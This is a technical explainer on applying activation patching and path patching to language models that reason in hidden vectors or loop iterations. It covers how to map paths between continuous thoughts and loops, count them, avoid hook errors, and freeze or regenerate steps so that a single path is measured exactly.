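# Path patching across latent reasoning steps

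## Hidden-state reasoning models and activation patching

Path patching is a technique for tracing how information moves inside a neural network. A researcher changes the signal along one connection, holds every other connection at its original value, and measures how the output changes.

Activation patching can be applied to language models that do part of their reasoning without writing it out. Most models work through a hard problem by writing intermediate steps as text, which is called chain of thought. Some newer models carry out such steps in hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers that never become words. Each of these hidden steps is called a latent step, and there are two kinds. A continuous thought is a hidden vector that the model feeds back to itself as its next input, in place of a word. A loop iteration is one pass through a block of layers that the model applies repeatedly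 with the same weights.

Suppose a hidden-state reasoning model computes an intermediate value in its second latent step. The final computation may read that value directly from step two. Alternatively, step three may copy the value or combine it with something else, in which case the final computation may not read from step two directly. A correct answer doesn't show which route the value took.

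### What a transformer passes along

The models discussed here are all transformers, which work on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each position in the sequence. Layers update these vectors one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, in which whatever one layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

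Attention works with three further vectors. Each position multiplies its residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Position t then compares its query with the key of each position j, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

αₜⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₜ · kⱼ / √d), and the result at t is Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the query vector. The match between position t's query and another position's key determines how much of that position's value is passed to t. A mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so information only flows forward through the sequence. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

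Once the model has computed a position's keys and values, they stay fixed, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The answer position reads the question and any earlier latent steps from this cache.

The other piece of background is the gradient. If a score y depends on a hidden vector h, the gradient of y with respect to h lists how fast y changes with each coordinate of h. A small change δ in h changes y by roughly the gradient times δ, summed over coordinates. Training uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, and the same backward pass also computes gradients with respect to its hidden vectors. If the function is curved, the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to how y changes further away.

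### Continuous thoughts: Coconut and CODI

A language model ordinarily ends each pass with a hidden vector, uses it to pick a token, and starts the next pass from that token's embedding (its input vector). *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a model that skips the token and its embedding during a latent phase. A marker after the question starts this phase. The last-layer vector at each position then becomes the input at the next position, until a second marker returns the model to words. Hao and colleagues tried letting a classifier decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and they mostly used that.

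Ordinary text contains no examples of good continuous thoughts, so training proceeds in stages. The model first learns from complete written solutions. At stage k, k·c continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, with c = 2 for arithmetic word problems and c = 1 for logic puzzles. The loss covers only the remaining text, so training rewards a thought for making later text easier to predict, not for resembling the step it replaced. Each thought needs the previous one as input, so n thoughts require n + 1 forward passes, with a key-value cache to avoid repeated computation.

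On GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut reached 34.1% accuracy using six thoughts. The same base model scored 16.5% when trained on answers alone and 42.9% when it wrote out its steps. Without the staged curriculum, Coconut's accuracy dropped to 14.4%.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both teacher and student. The model learns to write solutions step by step as the teacher, and to produce six continuous thoughts followed by the answer as the student. An extra loss term pulls the student's hidden vectors toward the teacher's across all layers at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's solutions omit their last step because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it, leaving little reasoning in its vector at the colon for the student to imitate. Keeping that step lowered accuracy on GSM8k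 from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the extra loss term lowered it to 24.5%. CODI's 43.7% was very close to the 44.1% of a GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps.

One formula covers both designs. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where x is the question, F is the transformer, hₜ is the last-layer vector at the newest position, and the e's are the inputs at the thought positions. In Coconut, g does nothing. In CODI it is a two-layer network followed by normalization. F takes in all the earlier thoughts along with the latest one, so thought five can get a value from thought two through attention, through the chain of fed-back vectors, or through some mixture. And neither training method assigns particular work to particular thoughts. There is no reason to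 assume that the second thought holds the second step of a written solution.

### Loop iterations: Huginn and Ouro

A looped model stays at the same position in the text and runs some of its layers again. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this type, known as Huginn, with three parts: a prelude P of two layers, a core R of four layers, and a coda C of two layers. Only the core repeats:

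e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, output = C(sᵣ)

With r = 32, the eight physical layers unfold into 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132. The starting state s₀ is random noise, and the embedded input e enters the core afresh in every iteration: a learned matrix merges it with the current state before the four layers run. Geiping and colleagues chose this combination because it steadies the loop and helps the state settle to the same place whatever the starting noise. (A patching experiment should still use the same noise in all its runs, or part of the measured difference may come from the noise.)

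During training, the number of iterations varied randomly from sequence to sequence, and gradients were backpropagated through only the last eight. The loss was computed only from the coda's output. The trained model solves none of the GSM8k problems with one iteration and more than a third with 32, so the extra iterations clearly help on these problems.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) loop Ouro's whole stack of layers four times, with no separate core. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion one. The team began training with eight loops and cut the number to four after the loss started to spike. The output of one loop is the entire input of the next, whereas Huginn also feeds the original input back in. In each loop, every head computes new queries, keys and values with the same matrices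 (Mu and Wang, 2026, *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*), so any difference between loop one and loop three at a given head comes from the vectors going in.

Ouro can also produce a prediction after every loop. A shared readout turns each loop's final vectors into token probabilities, and an exit gate estimates how likely the model should be to stop there. The training loss averages the prediction errors of all four loops, weighted by those exit probabilities p(t), and subtracts a bonus for spreading them out:

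loss = Σₜ p(t) · errorₜ − β · H(p)

H is the entropy of the exit probabilities, and β sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, later loops would get more weight, improve faster, and then get even more weight, until the gate always chose the last one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) identifies this supervision as a main difference between the two looped models, since training pushes the end of every Ouro loop to be directly readable as words but does not do this for Huginn's intermediate states.

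### Reading a latent step is not enough

The easiest way to study a latent step is to decode it. Shen and colleagues ran CODI's latent thoughts through the model's vocabulary matrix and looked for the intermediate results of the written solution among the top five tokens. They found a match 97.1% of the time on correctly answered problems with one intermediate result, and 75.0% of the time on those with three.

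Aswal and colleagues applied a similar readout to a control model that has no feedback between thoughts, only learned placeholder tokens in their positions, and its overall match rate was higher than CODI's. A high match rate is therefore not strong evidence for step-by-step reasoning, since a value can be readable from a vector even if the model doesn't use it there.

Deleting the thoughts at test time lowered Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k from 35.7% to 7.7%, but barely changed it on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about paths through a graph, where it went from 98.0% to 97.8%. The same training recipe therefore produces thoughts that matter a great deal on one task and that the model can apparently do without on another. However, deletion is a blunt test because it removes everything a thought contains, and the model may have a fallback that it uses only when the thoughts are missing.

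### Patching a latent step

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces one internal value in a run of the model with the value from another run, recomputes everything that depends on it, and checks whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt and runs the second prompt normally, then runs the second prompt again with the vector at one layer and position replaced by the saved vector from the same place. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

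For latent reasoning it helps to have a task with known intermediate values. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, use a two-hop sum over the whole numbers from 0 to 49. The model sees x₁, x₂ and x₃ and must produce s₃:

s₂ = x₁·x₂ + 1 (mod 50), s₃ = s₂·x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. The second line uses s₂, so a model that works step by step must store that value somewhere before it can finish. Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model on this task. The model has three layers, two heads per layer and six continuous thoughts.

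For example, a clean run with inputs 7, 3 and 4 gives s₂ = 7·3 + 1 = 22 and s₃ = 22·4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50. For the corrupted run, Liang and Pan double one input modulo 50. Doubling x₂ changes it from 3 to 6, so s₂ becomes 43 and s₃ becomes 173, which is 23 modulo 50.

We then run the corrupted input again and, at the model's second thought, overwrite the residual-stream vector after, say, layer 2 with the vector from the clean run. The patch affects layer 3 at that thought, the vector that the model feeds back, thoughts three to six, and the answer. The prompt still contains a 6, and the patched thought still has corrupted keys and values in layers 1 and 2, because the model computed those before the patch. If the answer nevertheless changes from 23 to 39, the patched vector was enough to undo the corruption. It presumably held s₂ = 22, although a clean copy of x₂ could have the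 same effect if later layers did the multiplication.

Liang and Pan score each patch by the share of lost accuracy that it recovers:

lift = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

All three accuracies measure how often the model gives the clean answer. The corrupted accuracy can be above zero because some corruptions don't change the answer. With inputs 8, 3 and 25, doubling x₂ changes s₂ from 25 to 49, but the answer is 26 either way, because multiplying by 25 modulo 50 preserves only whether a number is odd or even. Aswal and colleagues take the corrupted run from another question in the dataset and compare the model's full output probabilities. This comparison also detects patches that move the model toward the clean answer without making it give that answer.

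The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish putting clean values into a corrupted run, which tests whether they suffice to restore the answer, from putting corrupted values into a clean run, which tests whether the answer depends on the clean ones. If two thoughts each hold a usable copy of s₂, corrupting either one alone may do no damage, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. When the answer needs two values at once, restoring only one of them may not restore the answer, even though the answer depends on it. If the corrupted run had also doubled x₃, restoring s₂ = 22 would give 22·8 + 1 = 177, or 27, which is still wrong.

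### Where whole-step patching stops

In Liang and Pan's model, clean vectors at the first two thoughts recovered most of the answers lost to a corrupted x₂. A successful patch at thought two shows that the step matters, but not how its information reached the answer. The answer position could have read thought two directly from the key-value cache, or thought three could have received the value and passed it to thought six, with the answer position reading only thought six. Counting only the thoughts where the value might stop on the way, there are sixteen possible routes from thought two to the answer, because each of thoughts three to six is either on the route or off it. The patch makes the clean value available to all of these routes at once.

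Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small version of the same ambiguity. Component A may affect C only through B, or it may affect C directly while B also reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching whole components does not distinguish the two cases.

Patching the later thoughts one by one doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. If patching a clean vector into thought five recovers nothing, thought five may be irrelevant, or it may hold s₂ while the answer position reads mostly from earlier thoughts, which are all still corrupted.

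Looped models have a more extreme form of the problem. Replacing Ouro's vectors at every position at the end of loop two with clean ones must fully restore the answer, because loop three has no other input. This would happen whatever the model had computed in loop two, so we learn nothing about the model from the experiment. In Huginn the same replacement could fail, since the corrupted input enters again at the next iteration. An informative patch to Ouro has to be narrower than a whole loop, at one position or one head, and even then every later loop responds to it.

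Path patching separates the routes by giving one later component the clean value while all the others still receive the corrupted one. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents it as an extension of activation patching to the connections between components. How can an experimenter exactly isolate a path when each latent step feeds the next?

Patching every location also takes a lot of compute. Liang and Pan's three-layer model needs 48 patched runs per corrupted example, one for each combination of four depths and twelve positions. The larger Ouro model applies 192 layers to each position, so a forty-token prompt has 7,680 places to patch, and dividing layers into heads or pairing places into paths adds more. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch from the gradient of the answer's score, which a single backward pass computes for all of these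 places. These estimates may not be able to replace the patched runs, because the difference between the two runs' values may be far too large for a linear approximation.

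## Mapping the steps and the paths between them

Before patching a path, experimenters need to know which connections exist. They usually map these by drawing the computation as an unrolled graph, in which every latent step has its own node, even when the steps share weights. An arrow runs from one node to another if the later one takes in something the earlier one produced. All the arrows follow the order of computation, so a path can't return to a node it has left, and the number of paths is finite.

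An arrow means only that information could travel along that route, and patching tests whether it does. Omitting an arrow is more serious than including an unnecessary one, which only adds some extra runs. If an arrow is missing, the experimenter never tests that route and may credit its effect to another one.

### Two channels between continuous thoughts

Coconut and CODI place their thoughts at successive positions in the sequence. Write h(t, ℓ) for the residual-stream vector at thought t after layer ℓ, in a model with L layers. Leaving out normalization, thought t passes on a fed-back vector and a set of cache entries:

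e(t+1) = g(h(t, L))

k(t, ℓ) = W_K h(t, ℓ−1), v(t, ℓ) = W_V h(t, ℓ−1), for every layer ℓ

The fed-back vector goes only to the input of the next thought. Every later position can read the cache entries, but its layer ℓ can read only the entries from layer ℓ.

The path s₂ takes affects how much computation can follow it. Suppose layer 2 of Liang and Pan's three-layer model finishes computing s₂ at thought two. A later position can read it from the cache only in layer 3, which leaves a single MLP to process it at that position. If the fed-back vector carries s₂, thought three receives it as input to the first layer and can use all three layers. So a calculation that needs several layers after s₂ is computed probably has to go through the fed-back vector at some point.

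An ordinary patch to the residual stream can change both channels at once. To separate them, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, copy the cache, the current hidden vector or both from a run on another problem and compare the results. Liang and Pan isolate the cache with an attention knockout that stops the answer position from attending to the thoughts. This removes the cache arrows into the answer and leaves the chain of fed-back vectors intact.

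Besides the thoughts, the map needs nodes for the question tokens and the marker that opens the latent phase. The marker produces the first fed-back vector, and in Liang and Pan's model a probe can already decode s₂ there after layer 2. The question tokens stay in the cache, and several attention heads at the answer position put most of their weight directly on x₃, bypassing every thought.

### Nothing reads the last thought's output vector

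In the example code that Shen and colleagues published for CODI, there is no path from the sixth thought's output vector to the answer. The model first processes the question and the opening marker. A loop then runs six times, and each pass produces a new vector and a longer cache. The next call receives the closing marker, the answer text and the cache. The code puts the vector from the sixth pass through CODI's projection network but never uses the result.

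The Coconut paper is less clear. Its formula for the model's inputs after the closing marker lists one more fed-back vector than there are positions between the markers, so the formula can't settle the question. But Hao and colleagues count seven forward passes for six thoughts, which agrees with CODI's code. The first six passes each produce a thought, beginning with the output at the opening marker, and the seventh covers the remaining text. The sixth thought is therefore an input, followed by the closing marker's ordinary embedding.

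Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) worked with the published code of both models and also draw them this way in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Their diagram has seven output vectors, numbered 0 to 6, and the model feeds back only 0 to 5. Their "Latent 0" comes from the opening marker, so it helps to check whether a paper's "third thought" means a position or the vector that position outputs. Aswal and colleagues also had no gradients to collect for the last thought's output in Coconut or CODI, as one would expect if the answer doesn't depend on it.

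Thought six therefore affects the answer only through its cache entries. The final layer's keys and values are computed from h(6, L−1), so nothing the final layer adds at thought six can reach the answer. A patch there recovers nothing in any model of this design, so a zero in that cell of a results grid is not a finding about the model. The same is true of a test that replaces only the hidden vector after the sixth thought. An easy way to check this on a new checkpoint is to overwrite the vector with noise and confirm that the answer's scores don't change at all.

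### Counting the paths in a six-thought model

If for now we draw one arrow from each node to every later node, a graph of six thoughts and one answer node has 7·6/2 = 21 arrows. Thought one has 2⁵ = 32 paths to the answer, because a path can include or skip each of the five thoughts in between. The same method gave sixteen paths from thought two.

Now give the two channels separate arrows. Five pairs of neighbouring thoughts gain a second arrow, for a total of 26. Let N(t) be the number of paths from thought t to the answer. Thought six has only its cache arrow, so N(6) = 1. For the others,

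N(t) = 2·N(t+1) + N(t+2) + … + N(6) + 1

where the final 1 is the direct cache read by the answer. Working backwards from thought six gives 1, 3, 8, 21, 55 and 144, so thought one has 144 paths to the answer. If we had wrongly drawn a feedback arrow from thought six, we would have counted 233. The number grows quickly with the length of the latent phase: twelve thoughts would give 46,368 paths.

These counts treat everything after the thoughts as one node. The closing marker can also relay information, because it attends to the thoughts and the answer position attends to it. Giving the marker its own node doubles the count to 288.

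The clean and corrupted runs also need matching nodes, or there is no obvious place to put a saved value. The nodes match automatically when the number of thoughts is fixed. When a model may stop at different steps, Ding and colleagues align the thoughts by counting back from the end and leave unmatched entries alone. Prompts of different lengths also misalign token positions, so Mu and Wang use prompts with equal numbers of tokens in their synthetic tests.

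### Connections between loop iterations

A looped model stacks its latent steps in depth instead of laying them out along the sequence. Each Ouro loop has its own keys and values, so a position in loop three attends to earlier positions only through loop three's entries. If each loop is drawn as one node, Ouro is a chain with a single path from loop one to the answer.

Branches appear when each position gets its own node. Suppose a fact is given at one token position and the model answers from the final position. The fact can move from the first position to the second in any of the four loops, which gives four routes. A third position between them could also receive the fact in one loop and pass it on in the same loop or a later one. That adds ten routes, for a total of fourteen.

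Finer maps also need arrows that skip loops, because what a head writes to the residual stream in loop one may still be there in loop three, after the normalization between loops. Whether later loops can use it is an empirical question.

Huginn has one more kind of connection, because the input is re-injected at the first core block of each iteration. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, write the model out as 2 + 4r + 2 blocks, or 68 with sixteen iterations. With one node per iteration, the state after iteration nine has a single path to the output, while the embedded question has sixteen, one for each iteration where it can enter. Each injection needs its own arrow, because with a single arrow for the input, replacing the question in iteration nine alone would look the same as replacing it in every iteration from nine onward.

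For Ouro, the map also depends on which loops' keys and values are cached. Zhu and colleagues found that the prompt needs a separate cache for each of the four loops. For tokens the model generates itself, keeping only the last loop's keys and values changed accuracy on GSM8k by no more than 0.3 points and cut the memory to a quarter. With this shortcut, loop one at a new token reads loop four's entries for earlier generated tokens, so the graph has arrows from loop four at one position to loop one at a later position. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the shortcut is unsafe in long generations. The shortcut makes no difference if the experimenter measures only the first token after the prompt. For longer answers, keeping all four caches is simplest because the graph then stays the same throughout.

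### One node for every firing of a shared layer

Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a function attached to a layer that runs each time the layer runs. In an ordinary transformer, each layer runs once per forward pass, but in Ouro-2.6B, each of the 48 layers runs four times. A typical recorder saves the activation under the layer's name, so each loop overwrites the previous loop's activation and only loop four's remains. Wang and Reid point out that the program raises no error and the saved tensor has the expected shape.

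Their remedy, virtual unrolling, gives each firing of a layer its own number v:

Ouro-2.6B: v = 48·step + layer

Huginn: v = 2 + 4k + i, for core block i in iteration k

All counts start at zero, so layer 26 in Ouro's third loop has index 48·2 + 26 = 122. Wang and Reid replace the model's real list of layers with a list of stand-ins, each with a hook that responds only to its assigned firing. The rest of their software can then treat Ouro as an ordinary transformer with 192 layers.

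Patching has the same problem in reverse. Unless it counts firings, a hook that overwrites a layer's output will do so in all four loops, even if the experimenter meant to patch only loop two. Continuous-thought models have this problem too, since they call the whole network repeatedly. CODI's example code makes eight calls: one for the question, one for each of the six thoughts, and one for the closing marker and answer. Coconut, as Hao and colleagues describe it, needs seven, because it processes the sixth thought in the same call as the text after it. Code that finds the sixth thought by counting calls would therefore work on one model and fail on the other.

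Wang and Reid list three further errors that give no warning:

- Huginn's code divides its iterations into a phase without gradients and a phase with them. If the caller passes a single number of steps, all of them go into the phase without gradients, and every gradient through the loop is exactly zero.
- Huginn's starting noise changes from run to run unless the experimenter fixes the random seed.
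- Gradient checkpointing, a way to save memory by recomputing layers during the backward pass, triggers the hooks again and throws off the count of firings.

They test for such errors by checking that each layer gives different activations each time it fires, that the last numbered state reproduces the model's own output scores, and that repeated runs match bit for bit. Mu and Wang add a check suited to patching, in which they replace a value with itself and confirm that the output stays identical.

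A head needs four nodes, one for each loop, even though its weights are the same in every loop. One reason is formal. A head's output in loop one can influence the same head in loop two. If both loops shared a node, that influence would be an arrow from the node to itself, and a path could follow it any number of times. "The direct effect of this head" would also have no clear meaning, because the head's later output would be downstream of its earlier output.

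The other reason is that the firings do different things. Mu and Wang took two-hop questions that Ouro got wrong after loop one and right after loop three. They replaced the loop-one queries at the final position with loop-three queries from the same heads. This corrected 90% of the errors in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one, while loop-three queries from other examples did about as well as chance. Mu and Wang also cite a study of Ouro-2.6B in which a patch to a head's output could lose its effect one loop later. Averaging the four firings, or patching them together, would hide both results.

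The arrows out of a shared layer can also differ between iterations. In a sixteen-iteration run of Huginn, the fourth core block sends its output to the first core block fifteen times and to the coda once. Lu and colleagues suggest that having these two destinations may explain why the fourth block's states decode so differently from those of the other three.

### How fine to go

A node can be a whole step, one layer within it, one attention head, or a single query, key or value. For a GPT-2-sized model with twelve layers, twelve heads per layer and six thoughts, the number of cache arrows between thoughts and into the answer rises like this:

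| One arrow for each | Cache arrows |
|---|---|
| pair of steps | 21 |
| pair of steps and layer | 252 |
| pair of steps, layer and head | 3,024 |
| pair of steps, layer, head, and key or value | 6,048 |

The five feedback arrows are in addition to these. Queries belong to the position that does the reading, and they add another 864 places to intervene. Loops add even more. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, so unrolling all four loops gives 1,536 head nodes at a single position. These form 1,167,360 possible sender-receiver pairs in which the sender's layer runs before the receiver's, compared with 70,656 without the loops.

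Those are single arrows, and there are far more whole paths. At a given position, a signal can pass through each attention part and each MLP or bypass it in the residual stream, so even one pass through GPT-2's 24 such parts has 2²⁴ paths, or nearly 17 million. No experiment patches them all, and exact patching needs a short list of candidates. The length of that list depends largely on the choice of nodes.

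Coarse nodes can combine causes that a researcher would want to separate. Ding and colleagues note that if patching a whole thought changes the answer, the cause could be the current hidden vector, the keys that direct attention, the values that carry content, or a long stretch of cache history. They partly address this by using nodes of intermediate size. In GPT-2, they patch all twelve layers of the cache, then the last four, the first eight, and two pairs within the last four, which narrows down the location without a separate run for every layer.

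The drawback of very fine nodes is that patching them can put the model into states it would never reach by itself. Patching only the values, for example, combines one problem's values with another problem's keys. Ding and colleagues accept such mixtures when testing whether a part is sufficient. If a key-only patch fails, they conclude that the keys can't carry the answer alone, not that the keys are irrelevant.

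An experiment by Mu and Wang shows how large the distortion can be. Ouro-2.6B's accuracy on their two-hop questions normally rises by 33 points between loop one and loop three. When they held the values of the two relevant facts at their loop-one state during the later loops, accuracy fell to about 22 points below its loop-one level. When they held the keys as well, a larger intervention, the model kept 41% of the gain. Much of the damage in the first test therefore seems to come from pairing old values with new keys, so testing the values alone would have overstated how much the model depends on updating them. In Ouro-1.4B, holding the keys too made no difference.

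A signal can also be spread too widely for a fine patch to detect. In a GPT-2 version of CODI, Ding and colleagues could transfer another problem's answer by copying the values from consecutive cache positions, but copying a single position had a much weaker effect. It therefore makes sense to patch whole steps first and split only those with a clear effect. This saves many runs but can miss a step in which two heads push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out.

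## Patching one path exactly

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) developed path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John are in a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the missing last word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Some attention heads write this answer directly, while others only influence what those heads attend to. Patching a whole head mixes the two roles, because the change also affects every later head.

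### Patching between two attention heads

The method needs two inputs: the original sentence, and the same sentence with three unrelated names in it. It also needs a sender, which is the head whose output the experimenter replaces, and one or more receivers, which are the components that get to see the replacement. The experimenter then

1. runs the model on both sentences and saves every activation;
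2. runs the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the other sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs;
3. records the value that each receiver would take in this run;
4. runs the original sentence once more with the recorded values at the receivers, and lets everything after them respond.

The second step isolates the connection between sender and receiver by holding fixed the output of any head between them, which would otherwise respond to the change and pass it on. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and normalization layers recompute, so a signal that goes from one head through an MLP to another still counts as direct. The meaning of "direct" always depends on which components the experimenter holds fixed.

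If the receiver is the final residual stream, patching measures the sender's direct effect on the answer scores. The receiver can also be the query, key or value input of a later head. Wang and colleagues started with the final residual stream and tried every head as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing the output of three of them sharply lowered the preference for "Mary", and replacing the output of two others raised it. The team then used the queries of those three heads as receivers and found four earlier heads that influence where those three attend. They continued backwards in this way and found a circuit of 26 heads.

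Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the same circuit by patching whole heads. They found at most one of the three heads that write the name, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

Patching only one input of the receiver can also show what a connection does. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to keep track of symbols in two registers, where each new symbol came with an instruction to store or ignore it. They changed one "store" to "ignore" and passed the change from the first layer's heads only to the second layer's keys. The second layer's attention moved away from that symbol in every case, so the keys determine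 whether the model can find a stored symbol later.

### A whole path in a three-step example

Wang and colleagues' procedure lets the signal spread freely after the receiver, so it fixes only one connection on the route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to whole paths. It writes the model as one formula, gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input, and sets each copy separately.

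A model with three latent steps that each hold one number is enough to show how this works:

z₁ = x, z₂ = max(0, z₁ − 1), z₃ = z₁ + 2·z₂, y = z₃ + z₁

The clean input x = 3 gives z₂ = 2, z₃ = 7 and y = 10. The corrupted input x = 0 gives zero everywhere. The value of z₁ can reach y directly, through z₃, or through z₂ and then z₃. With a copy of x for each of these paths, the formula becomes

y = a + b + 2·max(0, c − 1)

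where a takes the direct path, b goes through z₃, and c goes through z₂ and z₃. If all three copies are equal, this is the original model. To restore one path in the corrupted run, we set its copy to 3 and leave the other two at 0.

| Clean signal restored along | z₂ | z₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| no path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₁ → y | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| z₁ → z₃ → y | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → y | 2 | 4 | 4 |
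| all three paths | 2 | 7 | 10 |

The three path effects are 3, 3 and 4, and they add up to the full difference of 10.

Patching whole steps gives different numbers. Overwriting z₁ with its clean value gives y = 10, overwriting z₂ gives 4, and overwriting z₃ gives 7. We can't read these as shares of the answer, because their sum, 21, includes the longest path three times and the path z₁ → z₃ → y twice.

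Forgetting to freeze a step causes a similar error. Suppose we pass the clean z₁ to z₃ but also let z₂ change in response to it. Then z₃ becomes 7, and the connection from z₁ to z₃ appears to have an effect of 7 when its effect is only 3.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

The total effect of z₁ on y, which is 10 here, is the change in y when every path from z₁ to y carries the clean signal. The direct effect, 3, is the change when only the connection z₁ → y carries it. The indirect effect, 7, is the change when every path except the direct one carries it.

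These terms come from the study of cause and effect in statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also defined a path-specific effect, which is the effect of a change that travels along chosen paths while the input to all other paths stays at a reference value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that path patching computes a version of this effect for models without randomness.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example because the last step only adds its inputs. In a transformer they often won't, because attention multiplies weights by values and an MLP's response to one signal can depend on another. Restoring two paths together can therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

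### Freezing and regenerating continuous thoughts

Only the steps on the chosen path change, and the two saved runs already contain all the other values, so in practice patching doesn't require a separate copy of Coconut for each path.

Take the two-hop sum from earlier with inputs 7, 3 and 4. The clean answer is 39, and doubling x₂ changes it to 23. To restore the path from thought two through thought four to the answer, we would

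1. run both inputs and save each thought's input vector, keys and values;
2. compute thought four again from its corrupted input vector, using a cache in which thought two is clean and everything else is corrupted, and save its new keys and values;
3. compute the answer from a cache in which thought four has these new keys and values and everything else, including thought two, is corrupted;
4. check how far the scores moved from 23 toward 39.

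The second step replaces thought two's keys and values, not its share of the attention output. Clean keys can change how much weight thought four puts on every position, and this change is part of the connection's effect.

To follow the fed-back vector from thought two to thought three instead, we give thought three its input vector from the clean run and leave the whole cache corrupted. Thought three then produces new keys and values and a new output vector. To patch the path exactly, we keep either the keys and values or the output vector, whichever the path uses next, and discard the other.

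This is fairly easy to program, since Coconut and CODI compute each thought in a separate call and every call can have its own cache. But CODI's last call processes the closing marker together with the answer text, so if we give it the patched cache, the marker can read thought four as well and pass the signal on. We can remove that route by first running the marker by itself with the corrupted cache.

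Thoughts five and six stayed frozen in this recipe. If we regenerated them after thought four, the result would cover all eight paths from thought four to the answer, counting the cache and the fed-back vectors separately. The right choice depends on what we want to measure:

| Quantity | Frozen | Computed again |
|---|---|---|
| total effect of thought two | nothing after it | thoughts three to six, the answer |
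| everything that follows from the connection two → four | thought three | thoughts four to six, the answer |
| the single path two → four → answer | thoughts three, five and six | thought four, the answer |

Freezing a thought means holding fixed its keys and values in every layer, along with the vector it passes on. Holding only its input vector fixed is not enough, because the thought can still read the patched thought from the cache, which will change its own keys and values.

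Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, measure the total effect of a thought t in Coconut or CODI by overwriting its vector, usually with zeros, and regenerating all later thoughts. They also decode the answer early, at some later thought s, and record how much the change at t affected it. They draw each result as an arrow from t to s, but the measured effect includes every route between the two thoughts, so it is not a direct effect.

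Patching single heads in Coconut raises a further difficulty, because the model feeds each output vector back unchanged as the next input. Whatever a head writes at thought two can therefore pass through the residual streams of thoughts three, four and five without going through another head. If we hold only the heads fixed, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2, this route counts as a direct connection from thought two to thought six. For "direct" to mean "not through another thought", we have to hold the fed-back vectors fixed too.

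### Freezing and regenerating loop iterations

In a looped model, a path has to specify both the token position and the loop. Suppose a prompt for Ouro states a fact at its fifth token and the model answers from the final position. To test whether the fact moves directly between these positions in loop three, we run the corrupted prompt but let the final position read clean keys and values from token five during that loop only. In the other loops, it reads corrupted ones. The positions in between read corrupted ones in every loop, so they can't relay the fact. Loop four then runs normally at the final position. Repeating the test for each of the four loops isolates each direct path.

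This is practical because Ouro keeps a separate cache for each loop. We can process the whole prompt except its last token, replace token five's entries in the cache for loop three, and then run the last token, so only the last token attends to the new entries. If a hook overwrote token five's keys and values during an ordinary run, every later position could attend to them.

Huginn also receives the embedded question at each iteration. To measure the effect of this input at iteration nine, we use the clean embedding at that iteration and the corrupted one at all others, then recompute the later iterations.

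### What to put in place of the original signal

The replacement value largely determines what an experiment tests. Wang and colleagues found that using zero, the simplest choice, gave noisy results. They point out that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a built-in constant.

To remove a head completely, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would still contain the information that a name was repeated, because every one of those sentences repeats a name.

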